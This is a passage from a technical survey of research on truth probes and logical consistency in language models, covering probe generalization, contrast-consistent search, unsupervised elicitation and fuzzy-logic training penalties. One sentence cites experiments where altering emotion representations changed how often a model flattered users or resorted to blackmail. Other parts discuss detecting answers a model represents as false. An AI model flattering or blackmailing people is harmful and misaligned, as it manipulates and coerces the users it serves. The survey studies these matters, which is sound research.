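A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negations if it has picked up a property that coincides with truth only in affirmative sentences. One remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements. If a single linear probe then separates true from false in both kinds, the model has a common truth direction that the first probe missed. Herrmann and Levinstein included some negated sentences in training, but their probes still failed on others.

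Bao and colleagues argue that simple probes are strong enough, because the same four types failed on Llama-2-7B but succeeded on the largest Llama-3.1 model. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upward, the type of probe made almost no difference. They also checked whether a probe could create a truth direction by itself. On Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers in place of its trained weights, the four probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0. The differences between models are therefore probably real, but each model was read at only one layer, so the weaker models could still have a general truth direction at another layer.

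The model may also have misread the sentence. Bao and colleagues specified that the people in their statements about home countries were inventors, since someone else might share a name such as Thomas Edison. In everyday English, "or" sometimes means "one or the other but not both", which could explain part of the weaker performance on disjunctions. A tester can check for misreading by asking the model directly whether the negated or combined statement is correct. If it answers well, it has probably understood the sentence.

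Finally, the model may represent truth differently in affirmative and negated sentences. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives some support for this. Transformers trained on logical formulas handled new combinations of variables and of connectives such as "and", but did worse on new patterns involving negation. The paper concludes that they had not formed a unified representation of negation. Even then, a model can answer correctly if its later layers combine the fact with the "not", so a failed probe test at one layer does not by itself show a contradiction in the model's beliefs.

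### How close the probabilities come to obeying the rules

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested a probe's probabilities in 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The probe divides its probability among "true", "false" and "neither", which is for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They applied the probe to pairs of statements P and x, and then to the combined sentence "Given x, P".

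In the logic behind this test, "Given x, P" is true only when P is true, and it is neither true nor false when x is false. So the probability that "Given x, P" is true can't exceed the probability that P is true. The test consists of this inequality and three similar ones. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four.

Since the test fails a pair for even a tiny violation, Dies and colleagues also calculated how much the nine probabilities for each pair would have to change to become coherent. The typical change was 0.015 per probability for statements about cities, 0.052 for the medical uses of drugs, and 0.062 for word definitions. They call these adjustments modest, but the figure is a kind of average (the root mean square), so some errors can be larger. A value of 0.062 could mean that seven of the nine probabilities need no change and the other two are each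 off by 0.13.

The probes' training also pushes them toward coherence. Dies and colleagues trained them on correct labels, which never contradict each other, so a probe that predicts the labels well must be close to coherent whether or not the model's beliefs are logically organized. This may be why the probes came closest to coherence on the clear-cut statements about cities.

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu and Yan (2025) trained a separate network to compress a model's activations into a few numbers, under the constraint that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1. The recovered probabilities were more coherent than the ones the model reported, as expected given the constraint. They were also close to the true probabilities, which is better evidence that the activations contained information about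 them.

Schouten and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text changes the probe's readings. In one dataset, a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" comes before a hypothesis such as "The children are wet". In another, the hypotheses are answers to school science questions. They measured how much a relevant premise changed the probability the probe assigned to the hypothesis, then replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, which should not change that probability.

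A probe can respond sensibly to logical relations and still be badly affected by irrelevant text. In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe was trained on science questions without premises. When a relevant premise was added, the average probability the probe assigned to a hypothesis rose from 0.50 to 0.78 if the hypothesis followed from the premise, and fell to 0.24 if it contradicted the premise. But an unrelated premise moved the probability about 90% as far as a relevant one, and random characters moved it slightly further than a relevant one. Training the probe on examples that included premises reduced these unwanted shifts to between 50% and 60% of the shift from a relevant premise.

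### Distances between activations

Researchers can compare the activations for two prompts without a probe. Let h and k be the activation vectors at the last token of a clean prompt and a wrapped one, from the same layer.

- Squared distance adds up the squared differences between matching numbers: ‖h − k‖² = Σ(hᵢ − kᵢ)².
- Cosine distance ignores the lengths of the vectors and compares their directions: 1 − (h · k) / (‖h‖ ‖k‖). It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones.
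- Divergence compares attention patterns. When the network processes a token, attention gives weights to the tokens it can draw on, and these weights sum to 1. If the weights are p for one prompt and q for the other, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a squared distance of 25 but a cosine distance of 0, because the second is twice the first. Attention weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have a divergence of about 0.09. A wrapped prompt contains extra tokens, so the researcher must first match the tokens that both prompts share.

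These numbers mean little without a comparison, because the vectors in a layer often have a large component in common, which makes even unrelated prompts look similar. Researchers should also measure the distances between unrelated prompts and between harmless paraphrases in the same layer. A large distance doesn't show that the difference affects the answer, but researchers can test this by copying activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. They also use the distances as training losses to make a model process two prompts alike.

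For equivalent prompts, a small distance is evidence of invariance, but it says little about logical consistency. Imagine activations with only two numbers, one for truth and one for subject matter:

| Statement | Activations | Squared distance from the first | Cosine distance from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (2, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | (−2, 5) | 16 | 0.28 |
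| Oslo is in Norway | (2, −5) | 100 | 1.72 |

By either measure, "Paris is in France" is closer to its own negation than to another true statement, because it shares a subject with its negation. The network could not distinguish the two if the distance between them were zero, so their activations must differ, and in a regular way.

In the example, the negation is the mirror image of the statement because the truth number changes sign and the subject stays the same. A linear probe that uses only the truth number gives 0.88 for the statement and 0.12 for its negation, which sum to 1. Mirror images give probabilities that sum to 1 in any number of dimensions. If w has length 1, the mirror image of h across the boundary between true and false is h − 2w(w · h), and its score is w · h − 2(w · h) = −(w · h). Reversing the sign of the score turns a probability p into 1 − p.

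Schouten and colleagues used this idea to train a probe without truth labels. Their method, a variant of the older contrast-consistent search, searches for the direction in which statements and their negations come closest to being mirror images. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise measure closeness only along the truth direction. "A is to the left of B" and "B is to the right of A" should lie close together along it, and both should be far from "A is not to the left of B".

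### Agreement between layers

A network normally produces an answer only after its last layer, but researchers can apply the final step, which turns a vector into next-token probabilities, to the vector from any earlier layer. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, used this technique, known as the logit lens, on true-or-false questions. They read a provisional answer from each layer and calculated the share that matched the final answer:

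agreement = (number of earlier layers that match the final answer) / (L − 1)

Here L is the number of layers. In a 32-layer network, if 22 of the 31 earlier layers match, the agreement is 22/31, or 0.71.

On one set of logic puzzles, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a raw probability above 90% whatever the question. Xie and colleagues therefore adjusted each layer separately so that it favored neither answer overall. Without this step, the score would partly measure how often the final answer was "True".

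The tests used two Llama-2 models and two Mistral models, with questions about reading, coin flips and logic. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, wrong answers tended to have lower agreement than right ones. This pattern was used to improve a voting method in which the model answers a question 40 times and the most common answer is chosen. In the improved version, each vote is weighted by its agreement, so two votes for "False" at 0.9 beat three for "True" at 0.5. The weighting improved accuracy by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

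Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but lowered the agreement between layers, so low agreement doesn't always mean worse performance. An early layer's answer is provisional because the calculation isn't finished, and a harder question may need more layers. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of a simple fact became readable in the early to middle layers, but the truth of an arithmetic statement became readable much later. An arithmetic question could therefore produce low agreement even if the network made no mistake.

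High agreement between layers doesn't rule out contradictions, since every layer could answer "True" to both a statement and its negation. It is better understood as a sign of confidence in a single answer than as a test of logical consistency.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

Xie and colleagues also trained probes to predict the correct answer to the logic puzzles from Llama-2-7B's activations. Near the end of the model's reasoning, probes in the middle layers were more accurate than those in the last layers. The researchers suggest that the model computed information in the middle layers that it did not fully use in its answer.

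Bao and colleagues tried using such information to catch errors. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer a set of trivia questions 20 times each, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. A probe trained on simple factual statements classified 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were correct. This implies that about 80% of the answers it classified as false were wrong.

Bao and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, so the model sometimes wrote an answer to which it gave a low probability. A probe that classifies such an answer as false may still classify the model's most likely answer as true, so this result does not show that the model wrote things it believed to be false.

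The same caution applies to comparisons of accuracy. On the science questions used by Schouten and colleagues, Llama-2-7B's output was right 80% of the time and their best probe trained without premises was right 93% of the time, so the two disagreed on at least 13% of the questions. But the researchers trained that probe on labeled examples of the task and picked the layer where it did best. The probe may have learned to do the task from information in the activations, rather than detecting an answer that the model represented as true but did not output.

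### Do these representations count as beliefs?

Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for a belief-like representation are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The studies above test some of these conditions, but none tests all four on the same representation.

Probes are very accurate on simple facts, with a perfect AUROC for animal classes. But researchers can check accuracy only on questions whose answers they are sure of, which excludes most of philosophy and economics and almost any prediction about the future. On the questions they can check, the truth and what most people believe are nearly always the same. Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture a mixture of the two.

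The evidence for coherence is mixed. Probes on larger models generalize to negated and combined statements, and the probabilities in Dies and colleagues' study come fairly close to following the rules. However, the effect of irrelevant premises is evidence against coherence.

A truth direction that reverses from one subject to another would fail the uniformity condition, even if a separate probe for each subject could classify its statements perfectly. Bao and colleagues found considerable uniformity in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple statements could classify answers to exam questions in 57 subjects, and did so better than probes trained on those questions.

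Poulis and colleagues found clear limits to how well truth probes generalize in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the list grew to five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was still in the network but lay along a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees.

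To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and see whether the model's behavior changes as it should. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone about to go out in the rain. If a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, the model should stop recommending an umbrella and perhaps suggest a newspaper instead.

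Schouten and colleagues carried out a similar intervention on Llama-2-13B. When they shifted the representations of true premises toward falsehood, the probability of hypotheses that followed from those premises fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the probability of hypotheses that contradicted them rose. Because they measured these probabilities with the probe, the experiment shows that the representation of one statement influences that of another, but not that either influences what the model writes.

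Dies and colleagues examined the model's answers but did not change its activations. For each statement that the probe classified as true, they calculated how often its probability stayed above a threshold when the statement was combined with others that the model did not reject. They then paired statements with similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times on each. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in its answer shifted more for the less stable statements. The differences were small, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in the expected direction in only 11 of the 36.

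The evidence that a model uses its representations is stronger for emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four conditions to these representations and cites experiments in which changing them changed how often a model flattered users or resorted to blackmail. But uniformity is not yet established for emotions, and accuracy has no direct equivalent, since an emotion is not true or false in the way a belief is.

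*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that needs no access to the activations. The researchers ask a model many different questions about one case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and try to predict all its answers from a single number that stands for its belief. If the model behaves as though it has a coherent belief, that number should predict the answers fairly well.

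## Does a consistent internal signal have to track the truth?

Researchers usually train a truth probe on statements that people have labeled true or false. They can't do this for questions nobody can answer, and any mistakes in the labels carry over to the probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using logic instead of labels. The answer to a clear-cut question can't be both "yes" and "no", so they searched for a direction in the activations along which one answer is always classified as true and the other as false. They expected few features other than truth to behave this way.

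### Training a probe on logic alone

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer attached, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two versions, x⁺ and x⁻, form a contrast pair.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Burns and colleagues call this normalization.
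4. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability p of being true.

Without normalization, the most obvious difference between the two versions would be their last word. A probe could then be logically consistent by labeling every "Yes" version true and every "No" version false, whatever the question.

The training loss for each pair is the sum of two terms:

- Consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
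- Confidence: min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency term is the square of the negation gap. If it is used alone, a probe can minimize it by answering 0.5 to everything, which is useless. The confidence term rules this out by penalizing the smaller of the two probabilities, so at least one must be near zero. The confidence term also fails alone, because a probe could give zero to both versions.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
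|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss favors a decisive answer without favoring either one. A trained probe therefore sorts questions into two groups but doesn't show which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the more accurate one, so their evaluation used the correct answers to make this one choice.

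The experiments used six models, including T5 and GPT-J, and ten datasets covering film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. One model, T0, had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets, so the averages exclude it.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% |
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that each answer is equally common | 67.2% |
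| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% |
| Principal component analysis | 70.1% |
| Logistic regression trained on correct labels | 83.7% |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the difference between the two versions varies most from question to question. It has no explicit consistency term, yet it scored within about one percentage point of CCS.

The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the adjusted answers. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the difference between good and bad reviews.

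Burns and colleagues hoped that CCS would reveal what a model knows even when its output is false. To test this, they put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while its CCS probe rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most of the other models were hardly affected, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect to wrongly answered ones. So UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual rather than because it was imitating falsehoods.

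### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can have zero CCS loss without tracking the truth. For any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, some probe has zero loss and gives h(q) as its verdict on every question.

To prove it, choose the probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then:

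- The consistency term is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0.
- The confidence term is min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.
- The verdict, which CCS calculates as ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)], is ½[h(q) + h(q)] = h(q).

Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero, and this one is optimal because its loss is exactly zero. The proof doesn't depend on the correct answer to any question.

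Suppose, for example, that h(q) is 1 if the question contains the word "bird" and 0 if it doesn't.

| Question | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Verdict | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an albatross a bird? | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Is a salmon a bird? | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Is an albatross an organism? | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Is a salmon a virus? | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |

This probe is right half the time, but its loss is as low as that of a probe that gets every question right.

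A second theorem extends the result to probes that are less than certain. Wherever any probe's verdict differs from the chosen feature, we can replace both probabilities p with 1 − p. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the verdict and leaves the negation gap at 0.1.

For this theorem, Farquhar and colleagues had to correct the original confidence term, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. If a probe must give every input the same probability k, the original loss is (2k − 1)² + k². This is lowest at k = 0.4, which favors "false" without justification. Their version uses the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), so it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

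### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

The theorems show that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can use only what the activations contain. A probe that detected only the word "bird" would have a high loss, because both versions of a question contain the word and would get the same probability. For a low loss, the probe needs a direction that combines the word with the attached answer, so that "Yes" scores high when "bird" is present and "No" scores high when it is absent.

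Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice. They used three models, including DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and trained probes from 50 random starting points in each experiment. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, a standard method for grouping data.

In one experiment, half the prompts about film reviews, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". On Chinchilla, all three methods had classified the original reviews well, but with the extra words their accuracy fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

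A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion from a character, Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative." The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe would give the same results if it only detected whether her word matched the attached answer, so the probes need not have found a representation of her beliefs.

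In the subtlest experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it didn't include her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong topic for texts about companies while still doing well on other subjects. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the correct topic.

The distractions did not always work. On a topic classification task with "Banana" and "Shed" added, PCA and k-means still did well on Chinchilla. A version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions was also more resistant, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes tracked it. Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers even when the methods without labels picked out something else.

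Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed on more questions than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. They took this as evidence that the consistency term does little, since PCA has no such term. But PCA may reward consistency indirectly. Let X and Y be the positions of the two versions along some direction, each with an average of zero after normalization. The variance that PCA maximizes is

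Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E is the average over all questions. The first two parts are large when the versions lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last part adds to the total when they lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, use this formula to explain why CCS favors salient features, meaning those that account for much of the variation in the activations.

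### Removing the distractions

If training favors the most salient feature, researchers could remove distracting features and hope that truth is the most salient one left. Laurito and colleagues do this by changing the normalization.

An example with invented numbers shows how a probe can pick up a distracting word. Suppose that along some direction the "Yes" version of a review exceeds the "No" version by 3 if the prompt ends in "Banana" and by 1 if it ends in "Shed". Ordinary normalization subtracts the average difference, 2, which leaves +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", so the two words now look like opposite answers. Normalizing each group separately subtracts 3 from the "Banana" difference and 1 from the "Shed" difference. Both become 0, and the direction no longer separates the words. A direction that tracks truth still separates true from false answers after this step, as long as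 each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

Since researchers won't know which words or opinions are distracting, a clustering program has to find the groups. Laurito and colleagues first average the activations of the two versions of each question. This should cancel out the attached answer and whether it is true, leaving only what the versions share. They then use the program to group similar averages, and they normalize each group separately.

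They repeated several of the earlier experiments on Mistral-7B and got these accuracies. In the two rows labeled "Claims", the probes classified general claims, many of them common misconceptions.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clustering | PCA | PCA with clustering | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
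| Claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Clustering helped a lot with the random words, and helped CCS but not PCA with Alice's opinion. It made no difference to the claims. The probes did better when the prompt presented the answers as a careful professor's, and clustering couldn't remove this effect because every question had the same introduction. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

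The method also depends on the group averages containing no information about truth. If a group contained only positive reviews, normalizing it separately would remove the signal the probe needs.

The original distractions had less effect in Laurito and colleagues' experiments than in Farquhar and colleagues'. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B fell to around chance accuracy, but only a few followed her opinion. Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce the experiment about her dislike of capitalism on any of the three models they tried.

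### Would more logic help?

CCS uses only the negation rule, and stricter rules would exclude many irrelevant features. For instance, a probe that detects the word "bird" would violate the conjunction rule. It would output "yes" for "Is an albatross a bird?", "no" for "Can an albatross fly?" and "yes" for "Is an albatross a bird that can fly?", but the third answer can be "yes" only if the first two are.

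Conjunctions could also show which end of a probe's scale means "true", as Burns and colleagues suggest. If A is true and B is false, a probe with reversed outputs would label "A and B" true but A false, even though a conjunction can be true only if both its parts are.

But even a complete set of logical rules would not determine the truth, because false beliefs can be consistent with each other. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to last, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Those beliefs can satisfy the same rules as the model's own knowledge.

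Burns suggested in 2022 that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, in which case researchers could list them all and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. Even if there are, choosing between them requires evidence other than consistency.

### Drawing labels from a model by coherence

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for that evidence in the model's own predictions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, then fine-tunes the model on them. It gives each set of labels the score

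U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To calculate mutual predictability, the program shows the model all the labeled examples except one and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the missing label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the results. The total is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognizes. Simple rules determine which labels contradict each other. Two different answers to the same math problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than response B, B can't be better than A.

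Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

The four statements can be labeled true or false in 16 ways. If exactly one statement in each opposing pair must be true, 4 ways remain. All four are equally consistent logically, including the one that favors both lying and cheating. The two mixed labelings score lower on mutual predictability, because labeling honesty as more harmless makes the model more likely to predict the same label for correct code. The labeling that favors honesty and correct code also scores higher than the one that favors lying and cheating, because it fits the model's existing concept of harmlessness.

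Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long for a real dataset, so the program builds one up gradually:

1. It starts with a few examples, usually eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of relabeling the conflicting examples and keeps the one with the best score.
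4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it accepts the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

Step 2 can also return to an earlier example, so the program can correct its first random labels. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, starting with entirely wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels, the same models fine-tuned on existing labels, and CCS.

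| Task | ICM | Existing labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

For the first two tasks, the existing labels are the correct answers. For the third, they are the judgments of individual human annotators, and the test answers are majority votes. CCS and ICM are not directly comparable, because CCS only reads the activations of an unchanged model, whereas ICM retrains the model.

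ICM also identified which of two blog posts a man had written with about 80% accuracy, roughly the same as training on the correct answers, while human annotators reached 60%. In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a system that scores responses, then used those scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant was about as good on average as one trained with human labels, but worse at math and code.

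### How much does the logical term add?

Removing logical consistency from ICM made the results only moderately worse on common misconceptions. On the task of comparing responses, however, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable but useless. Wen and colleagues found that the best results were often just as good without the logical rules, but that failures became more common. They consider mutual predictability the more important term.

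The size of α supports this. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, so one contradiction, even counted in both directions, lowers the score no more than a fall of 0.04 in the summed log probabilities would. Lowering the probability of a single label from 0.90 to about 0.86 has the same effect. The penalty alone left many contradictions in the labels, so the search also repairs them directly in step 3.

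Logic is therefore meant to identify the truth in CCS, whereas in ICM the model's predictions identify the concept and logic is used to keep the search from giving every example the same label. ICM's two terms partly overlap, however, because a model that has learned some logic will also assign low probability to contradictory labels.

Much of the improvement may come from showing the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, gave models examples with random labels on the tasks that Wen and colleagues had used. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model's performance with no examples and with many correctly labeled ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so most of this gain probably came from seeing the form of the task. Wen and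 colleagues' controls show that the labels matter too, since ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why coherence can improve accuracy. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set, computed by conditioning each answer on the ones before it. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but it conditions each answer on all the others. The paper studies a learner that has a few correct labels and uses the model's probabilities to choose between the many answer sets that fit them. The learner's guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when those probabilities match the real pattern of correct answers as closely as possible.

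On this account, the information about truth comes from pre-training, and coherence is a way of extracting it. The guarantee assumes some correct labels, and extending it to methods without labels depends partly on a conjecture. The theory also implies that an error, such as a popular myth, will score higher on coherence than the truth if it fits better with the model's other predictions.

ICM also can't find a concept that isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. They told the model only to judge which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The concept also doesn't have to be factual truth. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used ICM to label moral judgments, and it outperformed every pre-trained model and chatbot they compared it with.

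### Tests on harder data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look more reliable than they are. They tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapping on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. In bootstrapping, which is related to ICM but needs less compute, a model labels examples repeatedly, using each set of labels to guide the next.

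The results support the idea that salience determines what a method finds. In one test, each method had to choose the correct one of two math solutions, and a distracting feature appeared in one of the two at random. When the feature was a character's agreement with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of grammatical tense.

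Another experiment used statements by politicians and others that had labels for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, almost every method gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions.

An unbalanced training set can also cause problems. If every claim in the set is correct, the "Yes" version is always true and the "No" version always false, so normalization should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS and PCA did perform significantly worse on math solutions when trained only on correct ones. Training only on incorrect solutions should have had the same effect, but both methods did as well as or better than on a balanced set, and Canavan and colleagues have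 no explanation for this.

The methods were also too confident about questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political value judgments, such as a liberal or conservative view of what the government should do. A good method would score the value judgments near the middle of its scale, but every method spread their scores about as widely as those of the math solutions.

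Adding a few labels from an easier task helped in some cases. One test was to classify sequences of computer commands as safe or malicious, with a training set that was 99% or 100% safe. No method without labels had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 on the smaller one.

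## How is a logical rule turned into a training penalty?

The consistency term in contrast-consistent search is a training penalty, but it covers only negation and trains a probe without changing the model. To train a model on other rules, researchers need a general way to turn a logical formula into a loss.

A logical rule is either satisfied or violated, so the number of violations has zero gradient almost everywhere and can't guide training. Let A be "an albatross is a bird" and B be "an albatross is an animal", so that A implies B, and suppose a model gives P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.4. If a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes", the model accepts A, rejects B and breaks the rule. Raising P(B) to 0.41 leaves the number of violations at one, and it drops to zero only when P(B) passes 0.5. A usable penalty must change slightly whenever the probabilities change slightly.

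### Degrees of truth

One solution comes from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Truth values run from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), and researchers use the model's probabilities as truth values. They then need a version of "and" that works on fractions. A t-norm, short for triangular norm, is a function T that turns the truth values of two statements into a truth value for both together. It must meet four conditions:

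- The order doesn't matter: T(a, b) = T(b, a).
- The grouping doesn't matter: T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c).
- Raising a or b never lowers the result.
- Adding a completely true statement changes nothing: T(1, a) = a.

Infinitely many functions qualify. Three are common, and they agree with ordinary logic whenever both values are 0 or 1.

| T-norm | Truth value of "A and B" | For 0.9 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
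| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.40 |
| Product | a × b | 0.36 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.30 |

If A has truth value a, then "not A" has truth value 1 − a. By De Morgan's laws, "A or B" has the same truth value as the negation of "not A and not B".

There are two ways to define "A implies B". One reads it as "not A, or B". The other, called the residuum, is the largest truth value r for which T(a, r) is no greater than b. With the Łukasiewicz t-norm, both give min(1, 1 − a + b), which is 1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5 in the example. With the product t-norm, "not A, or B" gives 1 − a + ab = 0.46, while the residuum gives min(1, b/a) ≈ 0.44.

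The penalty is 1 minus the Łukasiewicz truth value. This equals max(0, a − b), the amount by which the model violates the probability rule P(A) ≤ P(B).

In their 2019 study of sentence pairs, Li and colleagues chose the product residuum and took its negative logarithm:

penalty = max(0, log P(A) − log P(B))

For the example this is log 0.9 − log 0.4, or about 0.81. A dataset is one long "and" over all its examples, which is a product of thousands of fractions, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The logarithm also makes the ordinary training loss a special case. A labeled example is a rule whose premise is always true, so its truth value is min(1, y/1) = y, where y is the probability of the correct label. Its penalty is −log y, the usual loss for classification. Labels and rules can then go into the same sum, with a weight λ for each kind of rule.

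The same method gives penalties for longer rules. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence must contradict the third. If a model gives these three judgments probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the penalty is max(0, log 0.9 + log 0.8 − log 0.3), or about 0.88. A symmetry rule consists of one implication in each direction, and the two penalties add up to the absolute difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

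These penalties don't require labeled sentences. Li and colleagues built pairs and triples from randomly chosen image captions. During the first pass through the data, the symmetry penalty was above zero for more than 97% of the pairs, because any difference between the two probabilities counts, even if the decisions agree. The transitivity penalty was above zero for only 7% to 12% of the triples, because its premises seldom held.

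### How the operator steers the correction

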